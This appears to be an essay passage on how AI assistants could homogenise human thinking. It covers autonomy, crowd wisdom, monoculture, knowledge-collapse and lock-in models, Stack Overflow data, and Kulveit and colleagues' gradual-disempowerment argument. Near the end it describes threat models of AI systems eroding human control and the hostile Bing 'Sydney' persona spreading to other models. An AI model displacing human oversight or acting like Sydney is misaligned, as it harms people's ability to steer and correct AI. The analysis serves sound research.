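Homogenisation among other people could similarly reduce Hanna's autonomy by removing her options, without changing her mind. Suppose she wants to act in a theatre that performs in her region's dialect. She needs other actors, a playwright and an audience. If everyone else freely switches to the standard language, the theatre will close and she will lose that option.

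But Raz requires only an adequate range of options, and losing one theatre is very different from falling into a pit. He says people need options that let them exercise, throughout their lives, all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and caring for others. They must also be free to leave any of these undeveloped. A town would easily meet this standard even if its residents all wrote similar essays.

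Wall thinks the test is too easy to pass. An Old Order Amish community seems to meet it, though many people would say its members have too few options for autonomy. The test is also based on what humans in general need, but some options matter much more to particular people. A man who has organised his life around a family farm can't simply swap it for another job when the market drives such farms out of business. Hanna's theatre could matter to her in the same way if she had given it twenty years. Wall adds that a strong interest in keeping an option doesn't automatically entitle someone to make others pay for it.

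Which options disappear also matters. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so if assistants steered everyone away from joining violent sects, losing that option would not matter. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this view too strong, and Wall argues that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range. Even on Raz's view, the steering could violate the condition against manipulation.

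### Why groups benefit from different errors

The third argument concerns how well a group can judge and act together. Suppose $n$ people estimate a quantity whose true value is $t$. If person $i$ estimates $x_i$ and the average estimate is $\bar{x}$, then

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-t)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. This identity holds for any set of numbers.

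Suppose four engineers estimate how many tonnes an old bridge can carry, and the true value is 100. Working alone, they estimate 80, 90, 110 and 120. After consulting the same AI system, they all estimate 108.

| Estimates (tonnes) | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 90, 110, 120 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 108, 108, 108, 108 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
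| 88, 98, 118, 128 | 314 | 250 | 64 |

Every engineer is more accurate with the AI, since even the best two were wrong by 10 tonnes and are now wrong by 8. But the group's average used to be exactly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Now every engineer overstates the bridge's strength, so the average does too.

The estimates in the last row of the table are as varied as the original ones, but they average 108, so the group is no more accurate than when everybody copied the AI. Individual error increased by as much as the variance did. More variety helps the group only if its members' errors tend to cancel out.

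Even a modest tendency to make the same errors can remove most of the advantage of a large group. Suppose each person's error averages zero over many problems and has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected squared error of the group's average is then $\sigma^2(\rho+(1-\rho)/n)$, where $n$ is the number of people. With a variance of 250 and 1,000 people, this error is 0.25 if their errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.2, it is about 50, and adding another million people would barely reduce it.

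Experiments with people suggest that how influence spreads also matters. "How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect" (Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) found that seeing one another's estimates made people's answers more alike without making the group more accurate. "Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds" (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) found that groups could become more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When one person had much more influence, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right. An assistant that everybody consults is more like that central person than like a member with equal influence.

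This can happen without any individual losing agency. The four engineers might each have checked the AI's method and found it sensible. But if agency includes acting effectively on one's aims, a group has less of it when it wants a safe bridge but misjudges the bridge's strength.

### Algorithmic monoculture and narrowed science

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety.

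Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All three reject only 0.8% of good applicants. If the employers switch to one algorithm that wrongly rejects 10%, each makes half as many mistakes, but all three now reject the same 10% of good applicants. Those applicants have lost options in Raz's sense, even if their thinking is unaffected.

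*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can lose out as well. In its model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool, and each can use either its own judgement or a shared, more accurate algorithm. The paper proves that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the firms' hires would be better overall if both used their own judgement. As with Hanna's class and their stories about the sea, each participant has a good reason to make the choice that leaves the group worse off.

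How much this matters depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss is in several other models. Even a small total loss could fall mostly on the same few applicants.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that delegating decisions to AI could create a similar monoculture of advice. They expect the risk to depend on how many companies provide the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on them. Personalisation is one of several things they say could weaken the effect. It might, but the class with personalised assistants shows that it could restore variety without restoring agency.

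Science depends heavily on people making different mistakes and catching one another's. In "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI could create scientific monocultures, in which the questions and methods best suited to AI crowd out the rest. Scientists might then believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those AI could help test. They might also assume that AI has no standpoint, and so see less need for colleagues with different standpoints. Messeri and Crockett don't measure these effects, but their argument explains how a field could publish more while understanding less, and why its members might not notice.

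### When less variety is better

Some agreement makes cooperation possible. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster data in imperial units and another team's expected metric. Either system would have worked if both teams had used it. Sourati and colleagues, who worry about homogenisation, accept that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects. The argument about errors doesn't apply to such conventions, because there is no true value to estimate.

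Converging on the truth is also a gain. If all four engineers had estimated 100, their variance and error would both have been zero. Mill says that human well-being may almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer dispute. He thinks that losing practice in defending those truths is a real loss, but that it doesn't outweigh the benefit. He wants teachers to find a substitute for that practice, as Socrates did by questioning people who had merely adopted a received opinion.

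A lot of variety is also just error. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe judges who give very different sentences for similar crimes. A defendant gets one judge, not the average of all of them, so if her judge is severe, another judge's leniency doesn't help her. Likewise, if a town hires only one of the four engineers for the bridge, it should want the one who uses the AI. Variety is useful where people combine their judgements, as in elections, markets and science, or where one person can correct another.

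### The Hong–Page theorem

Sourati and colleagues also say that groups whose members reason differently consistently outperform groups of the most able individuals. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's "Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers" (2004), but the paper supports this claim less strongly than it appears to.

In Hong and Page's simulation, problem solvers look for the highest number on a large circle of random numbers. Each has a few fixed step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11 places ahead, and moves whenever a step leads to a higher number. A group stops when no one in it can find a higher number. Groups of randomly chosen solvers find higher numbers than groups of the best individual solvers, because the best ones use similar steps and tend to get stuck in the same places.

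Hong and Page also prove a theorem along these lines. It assumes, among other things, that whenever a group stops short of the best answer, some solver in the pool can improve on it. As the pool grows, the top performers become copies of the single best solver and get stuck in the same places, while in a large enough random group someone can always make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in "Does Diversity Trump Ability?" (2014) that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and that the simulation shows a benefit of randomness rather than diversity. Daniel Singer defended Hong and Page on the second point in "Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability" (2019). But Patrick Grim and colleagues found in "Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities" (2019) that groups of the best performers can beat diverse groups when the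 numbers on the circle are less random, so that what works in one place is a guide to what works nearby. Real expertise presumably depends on such patterns, as when ten surgeons remove an appendix better than ten people chosen at random.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish that diversity beats ability in general. But the criticism doesn't undermine the more modest point that people who get stuck in the same places can't help one another, which is enough to support the worry about monoculture.

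### Whose ways of thinking survive

A fall in variety doesn't show which group changed, as with the Indian and American writers who used AI autocomplete. Suppose people in one country rate the importance of family duty 8 out of 10 on average, and people in another rate it 2. If everyone converges on 5, both countries have changed. If everyone converges on 2, variety falls just as much, but only the first country has given up its view.

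Sourati and colleagues worry that models' bias towards wealthy, English-speaking populations creates an illusion of consensus. As an example of what people could lose, they describe how Native American Menominee children often group animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological type. Both ways are useful, but an assistant that always grouped bears with other mammals would teach only the biological one.

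Cultural dominance can also increase while variety rises. If some people in an isolated valley adopt foreign ideas from an AI assistant and others don't, the valley becomes more varied, but a foreign company now has influence there. People can also give up a tradition without losing agency. Parents may have good reasons to raise their children in English, and their own language may die out because thousands of families freely made the same choice.

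Whether this is unjust is a separate moral question. Valuing variety doesn't guarantee respect for other cultures, since Mill's own book praises the diversity of Europe while claiming that most of the world has, properly speaking, "no history". The fairness of the choice matters. If assistants work much worse in a family's own language, the family has to accept worse help to keep using it, which English speakers never have to do. It also matters what the loss does to people who have built their lives on the tradition, like Wall's farmer. There may also be an argument for preserving the tradition on behalf of people not yet born. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) uses Raz's requirement of adequate options to defend conserving nature, and one could try to defend conserving ways of thinking on similar grounds.

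The remedies can differ as well. If the Menominee trained and ran their own assistant, it could help preserve their way of classifying animals, but it might also make them more like one another.

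## Feedback between people and models

Every chatbot is part of a feedback loop in which models learn from people, people adopt some of what the models produce, and later models learn from those people. For example, an assistant that the Menominee trained today would learn from people who grew up without it, but its successor would learn partly from people who had used the first one for years.

A made-up example shows how the loop could amplify a small tendency, and how much the result depends on the number of people who stay outside it. Suppose 40% of birthday speeches praise the guest of honour's hard work, and preference training makes each new model recommend that theme 20 percentage points more often than it appears in the model's training data. If everyone follows the assistant, the share rises to 60%, then 80%, then 100%. If half the speakers ignore it and write as they always have,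 the share rises to 50%, then 55%, and never exceeds 60%.

Model collapse is different because people play no part in it. A model degrades because it trains on text that earlier models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024) and found that rare material gradually disappears. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's metaphors about time mentions a glacier. A sample of 100 of these metaphors has a 37% chance of containing no glacier, and a new model that learns only from that sample cannot learn the idea.

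Developers can guard against model collapse by keeping text written before chatbots existed, filtering out machine-written text or paying people to write more. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that none of these measures makes people's behaviour independent of AI again. If Hanna writes a speech by hand, a filter will correctly classify it as human-written, even if she learned from her AI assistant what a speech should sound like.

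The loop also makes cultural change harder to study. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue that models are getting better at describing a culture but worse at predicting how it will change, because AI now influences culture as well as reflecting it.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Feedback also works through how much effort people make. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a purely theoretical working paper, models a society in which good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. One is general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how infections spread, and the other is context-specific knowledge that is useful for a single decision, such as one patient's symptoms.

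A doctor who works through a difficult case finds an answer for her patient and adds a little to what medicine knows. Only the answer affects how hard she works, because her contribution to medicine is too small to make any difference to her. If an AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she works less, and medicine learns less from her. If this decline reinforces itself, the result is knowledge collapse.

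Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a simple rule for the stock of shared knowledge:

$$\text{next stock} = (1-d)\times\text{stock} + r\times\text{effort}$$

Here $d$ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each period, and $r$ is how much a unit of effort adds. If both are 0.1, an effort of 0.8 sustains a knowledge stock of 0.8, because the stock loses 0.08 and gains 0.08 each period. If AI cuts effort to 0.3, the stock falls gradually toward 0.3, reaching 0.75 after one period and about 0.47 after ten. People get better advice immediately, while the loss builds up slowly, so early studies would mostly find the benefit.

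In this version the stock shrinks but doesn't collapse, because effort stays at 0.3. However, people also have less reason to make an effort when there is less general knowledge to apply. For example, a doctor who understands a disease learns more from an examination than one who doesn't. Suppose that effort drops to 0.1 whenever the stock is below 0.5. If AI cuts people's normal effort to 0.55, the stock settles at 0.55. If a slightly better AI cuts it to 0.45, the stock falls toward 0.45, but once it is below 0.5, effort drops to 0.1 and the stock eventually does too. Taking the AI away at that point wouldn't help, because the stock would still be too low for people to have a reason to try harder.

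In the full model, effort changes smoothly, and the stock $X$ is the precision with which a community knows something that keeps changing. It follows the rule

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}}=\frac{1}{X+kE}+s^2$$

where $E$ is the community's total effort, $k$ is how much that effort reveals, and $s^2$ is how fast the world changes. Whether there is a tipping point depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. At that elasticity, halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth, so the condition is demanding.

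When the stock of knowledge $X$ is small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to $X^2$, while people supply effort proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. The figure of 4 is the elasticity at which these two exponents are equal. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, the effort people make falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, their effort only halves, so the stock recovers.

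| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI | Shared knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles at one level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Settles at a high level or falls to zero, depending on the starting stock |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting stock |

More accurate advice can therefore make people worse off even where there is no tipping point. It improves decisions now but reduces the general knowledge that makes the advice useful. As advice gets close to perfect, further improvements help less and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under some additional assumptions, welfare is highest at a limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

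The model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. But a patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. If an AI can carry out a decision as well as recommend it, people may get good results long after they stop understanding them. They would lose the ability to judge the AI, which matters for agency, but they wouldn't necessarily be worse off in the way the model describes.

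Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a regulator who deliberately makes AI advice less accurate. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes a temporary moratorium to rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. In the paper, the moratorium is unnecessary if enough knowledge remains, and it would fail if so little remained that the stock would keep falling even without AI. The cap could leave little room for error. In the case with a tipping point, if a society pools its knowledge very widely, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes shared knowledge to collapse completely.

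### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi wrote partly to correct claims on social media that the model proves AI will destroy human knowledge. The model proves that this would happen under certain conditions, and nobody has measured whether the main condition holds. Kallel and El Louadi expect elasticity to vary a great deal. Licences, liability and professional pride give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well, but people who care only about finishing a task may stop. Shared knowledge could therefore collapse in one field and grow in another.

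An elasticity above 4 seems unlikely in most professions, but an elasticity above 2 is enough in one of the paper's extensions, where people's contributions to shared knowledge fall with the square of their effort. Contributions could fall this way if people first drop the work that helps others, such as writing up what they found.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI's contribution would be a third term in the simple rule. If people's effort has fallen to 0.3, they still add 0.03 each period, and AI would have to add another 0.05 to keep the stock at 0.8.

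The original paper includes an extension in which AI generates knowledge. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it because the amount AI discovers is fixed. Kallel and El Louadi let that amount grow with accuracy, so shared knowledge could rise instead. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems that give better personal advice also discover more, and quickly enough to make up for the human effort they displace. AlphaFold shows that AI can add to general knowledge in one field, but it is little evidence of what AI can do in fields such as law or teaching, where new ideas are harder to check.

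Another objection is that the model's two categories of knowledge never change. People may be losing some kinds of expertise while developing others, such as judging an AI's work, but the model includes only the losses. Kallel and El Louadi accept that nobody knows whether the new skills make up for the lost ones. They also see past false alarms about tools such as writing and calculators as a reason to be sceptical of the alarm about AI.

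The proposed cap on accuracy may also be politically impossible. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to accept an international limit. Rules for particular professions are more realistic, since many professions already restrict who may give advice and how.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and doesn't overlap with the next. Robbins argues that overlapping generations would change the model's results about when collapse is stable. This seems plausible, because older people who learned without AI could go on teaching for decades. Their teaching would at least slow a collapse, though it wouldn't prevent one if they had no successors.

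Kallel and El Louadi propose testing their version of the theory by checking whether the AI's advice eventually gets worse in fields past the tipping point, as it runs out of new human knowledge to learn from. A decline would support their version, but the absence of one would not rule out the original model, in which the AI's accuracy is fixed and knowledge collapses while the advice remains excellent.

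### Stack Overflow

The best-known evidence that AI reduces shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and they fell to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four others to separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes. Two were Russian and Chinese equivalents, in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

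Programmers may have been having the same discussions somewhere else. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, partly tested this by looking at Reddit programming communities that covered many of the same subjects. Posts there should have risen if the discussion had moved to Reddit, but there was no detectable change. The discussion could still have moved to private chat groups, company wikis or a new rival site.

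Many of the missing questions probably went to ChatGPT. In a 2023 survey of developers that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed, ChatGPT users were less likely to post on Stack Overflow, though other differences between the two groups could explain this. A programmer who asks ChatGPT may get just as good an answer, but it stays in a private conversation and doesn't add to the public stock of knowledge, so other programmers can't find, correct or improve it. OpenAI can train later models on such conversations and pass the knowledge on to other users, but then it decides who gets it.

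The loss might not matter much if the missing posts were mostly repetitive. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes posts received, and similar declines among novices and experts, so ChatGPT wasn't only replacing poor questions from beginners. But Burtch and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated among newer users.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used AI to classify the difficulty of a sample about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7% three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in easy questions was concentrated in subjects that already had plenty of data. This is somewhat reassuring, because one more explanation of a well-covered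 topic, such as how to write a loop, adds little to what programmers know.

But these figures are shares of a falling total, so the number of advanced questions rose only if the total fell by less than about 72%. If the total fell from 100 questions a week to 25, for example, the number of advanced questions would have dropped from 15 to about 13, even as their share rose from 15% to 53.8%. Beginners' questions may also matter beyond their content, if asking them leads some people to join a community and later answer harder ones.

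There is good evidence for one step of the knowledge-collapse model, a fall in public contributions, but only on one website. Nobody has shown that programmers now share less knowledge overall, or that this has led them to make less effort. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they learn. If that were common, the mechanism would fail.

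### The lock-in hypothesis

A society could also keep plenty of knowledge but get stuck with the wrong beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that feedback between people and LLMs will lead a population to converge on false beliefs and become too confident to give them up.

In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate the same quantity. Each round, everyone makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells an AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, which everyone takes into account. People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its view came partly from them. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become more confident, the AI learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

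The outcome depends on the product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, where $N-1$ is the number of people, $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is the weight each person gives the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by roughly this product. If it is 0.9, the repetitions add up to $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ times the proper weight. People become overconfident, but they still approach the truth because this happens to all the evidence. If the product is 1.1, a measurement's weight grows more than a hundredfold in 50 trips. The earliest measurements go around most often, so chance errors in them outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that such a group has no chance of settling on exactly the right answer, though it might settle close to it.

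A chatbot with a billion users doesn't automatically meet the condition for lock-in. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1, which seems easy to satisfy. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. If an AI gave 100 people's combined beliefs only as much weight as one person's, $\lambda_1$ would be 0.01 and the product would equal $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

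Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small LLM, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with different opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert whose opinion was based on the group's own opinions, though the group didn't know this. On all four, the group ended up close to one extreme. However, the simulated people were all the same model, were told how much to trust the expert, and never received new evidence. Real people disagree more stubbornly and sometimes find things out for themselves.

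Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They used about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT for a year. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures suggested a decline after these switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

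Gradual trends don't easily explain a change that happens just as a new model version replaces an old one, but the feedback loop between people and models isn't necessarily the cause. The new version may be good at different tasks, so people may immediately start asking it about different things. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

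Laboratory experiments provide clearer evidence that bias can pass from people to AI and back. In "How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements" (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people to judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The participants leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI system trained on their answers leaned further that way, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased.

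An AI can amplify a bias simply because it is trained to be accurate. Suppose people call ambiguous faces sad 55% of the time. A program that can't tell these faces apart will match the most answers by calling every face sad, so a 55% tendency becomes 100%. Glickman and Sharot's experiment covered only one cycle of feedback and a judgement that few people care about. They also found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI, so the same influence can correct errors as well as spread them.

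### What would break the loop

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the group can get stuck even though everyone makes a new measurement each round. Giving the AI the measurements themselves, each counted once, helps more than giving it beliefs that it has already influenced. The engineers assessing an old bridge, for example, could send it the results of their load tests instead of the estimates they made after reading its last answer. An AI with its own source of evidence, such as experiments or mathematical proofs that a computer can check, would help for the same reason.

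This works less well for values and tastes, where there is nothing to measure. For those, the loop needs people who form their views without the assistant, like the speakers who kept the hard-work theme from going beyond 60%. A developer can't get this independence just by hiring people to write new text, since those writers may have used AI for years. Some people would have to go without AI long enough to develop their own habits, which also means giving up its benefits. Communities might make this easier. Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's programming groups stayed active because their members had stronger social ties than people on Stack Overflow, so they had reasons to take part that a chatbot couldn't replace.

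People also need to pool what they find. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, sharing human knowledge more widely always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, whatever the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi prefer this remedy to a cap on AI accuracy because professional bodies, universities and open repositories can start without an international agreement. They also suggest that AI companies could give free access to people who contribute data or corrections. But sharing has diminishing returns in the model, where each tenfold increase in the number of people who share eventually raises the AI accuracy a society can tolerate by only about as much as the previous tenfold increase did.

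Qiu and colleagues' model seems to imply the opposite, because adding people makes lock-in easier if the weights stay the same. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that people pool separate findings, each counted once, while Qiu and colleagues assume that they pool beliefs that already include one another's. Pooling therefore helps most when somebody checks where a claim came from and whether the people repeating it have separate evidence.

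How often developers retrain their models may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) studies an AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds them back. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve what people learn, but only if it updates slowly enough. Separate models trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every case the paper considered. Replacing them with one general model made learning worse on at least one subject, yet most people now use a few general models.

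## The argument that the loss could be catastrophic and permanent

A society that saw its shared knowledge shrinking could still change how it used AI. A loss of independent thought would be an existential catastrophe only if society also lost that chance to correct it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen. They presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2025 as a position paper, a format for defending a view instead of reporting results.

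*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a blog post by Jan Kulveit, summarizes the core argument that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because they need them, and will probably serve them less once human thinking is no longer useful. The part about culture is most relevant to the claims about human thought and agency.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which beliefs, customs and stories compete and the ones people copy most become common. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currency do. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, like parasites. But all of them have needed human minds, so an idea that ruined its believers could no longer spread.

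The Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy, so they depended on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful today. A doctrine spread by an AI system wouldn't need living believers to survive.

Suppose each believer in a doctrine converts an average of 0.5 people a year, and each year the doctrine ruins a share $h$ of its believers, who then stop preaching. The number of believers is multiplied by $1.5(1-h)$ each year, so it grows only if $h$ is below one third. If $h$ is one half, the number falls by a quarter every year and the doctrine dies out. Now suppose AI systems also recruit 1,000 people a year, regardless of what happened to earlier converts. The number of believers then settles at 4,000, and the doctrine ruins 3,000 people a year as long as the AI systems keep recruiting.

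The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, which limited how much they could harm people.
2. AI can increasingly create, choose and pass on ideas itself, including to other AI systems.
3. Ideas that serve people then lose their advantage, and ideas that suit AI systems gain one.
4. People who depend on AI to understand the world are less able to notice this or resist it.
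5. Economies and states that no longer need people don't correct the problem, and may make it worse.
6. The loss of human influence could therefore become permanent.

The idea that human minds filter culture has some experimental support. Guilbeault and colleagues review experiments in which people passed ideas along a chain, and less common ideas prevailed over more common ones when they suited human thinking better. But ideas that are easy to learn needn't be good for people. They also report that the shift towards images on social media helps stereotypes spread, because pictures are vivid and memorable.

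The filter was also never very strict. In the example above, a doctrine that ruins 30% of its believers a year still grows. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the communities that practised it. So the first premise holds only for extreme harms, although those matter most for a catastrophe.

### Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues' main example of an idea that spreads through machines is Sydney, a persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Its messages were emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and these posts and articles entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company.

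This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone planning it. But people did most of the selecting. Users shared the conversations because they found them fascinating, somebody had to write the prompts that brought the persona back, and developers now usually adjust their products to suppress it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the actual harm was small. An idea that kept spreading among AI systems even though people found it boring or harmful would be stronger evidence for the third premise.

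### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people keep what they have and may gain a great deal, but their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI systems produce most of what people read and watch.

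In absolute disempowerment, people also lose things they need. Culture might change too fast and become too strange for anyone to understand or benefit from. It might also become harmful, with AI systems using people as a resource in ideological battles that those people barely understand. Economically, people may struggle to afford land, energy or food even though their society looks rich.

Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment in culture isn't obviously bad in itself, but they worry that it would leave people less able to steer culture if culture later became harmful. Relative disempowerment therefore matters to the argument mainly as a possible step towards absolute disempowerment, and the argument needs a reason why people wouldn't stop before getting that far.

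### Buying, voting and choosing

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own companies and land, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. People would then have most of the money, so AI-made films, news and companions would have to please them. The critique also argues that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

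A commenter, apparently Kulveit, objects in a reply that this treats people's preferences as fixed. Culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence how they spend their money. The commenter adds that people with little money can already influence the rich, citing anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that affect right-wing political discussion in the United States.

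The critique's reply is that people would own and control the AI systems that produced culture. Another commenter doubts that producing more content brings more influence, because people have limited attention. If 1% of AI-made content defended human interests and was about as engaging as the rest, people who preferred it could choose it.

I think the reply is right that spending is not an independent check when AI affects what people want. But AI can affect preferences without controlling them, and persuasion experiments so far have mostly found effects that fade. Copying people who flourish should protect against harms that everybody recognises, such as illness or poverty. It would do less to protect a society that had come to admire people who never left their AI companions, because others would copy them.

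Voting has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass laws but ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The reply compares such politicians to the British king, since the government does many things in his name that he doesn't decide. Another commenter points out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he too defied Parliament. So formal authority can become empty, but this example is poor evidence that this happens unnoticed.

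### Noticing and resisting

Societies often learn to handle new dangers, as they have partly done with spam and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences cultural "antibodies" and fear that AI will create new dangers faster than people can develop defences against them. If a society takes ten years to learn to deal with each new form of manipulation, and a new one appears every twenty years, it faces an unfamiliar one about half the time. If a new one appears every two years, it faces five unfamiliar ones at once. But if AI also helped people learn to deal with each one in a year, they would face an unfamiliar one only half the time. Whether the premise holds depends on whether AI speeds up the arrival of new dangers more than it speeds up learning to deal with them, and nobody has measured that.

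Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In their scenario, people are mostly onlookers. Disruptive technologies have provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. People also tend to push back when they feel something threatens their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.

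Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect. That would help explain why resistance failed, but the state would have to be willing to use this power against its own citizens.

Jedlička's examples are strongest against the economic part of the argument. A weaver could see the machine that was taking his job, but someone whose assistant never raises a question may not know that she has lost anything. However, teachers, journalists and researchers already worry publicly about what AI does to thinking, so the danger is still visible.

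AI could also help people understand their situation. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares two kinds of AI assistant to prosthetic legs and a sedan chair. Both get you across town, but with the legs you do the walking yourself. The commenter hopes for "corrigible" AI, which would accept correction and act as part of its user, like the legs. The commenter admits that this is a concept and not yet a technical plan, and someone replying asks whether everyone would get such an AI.

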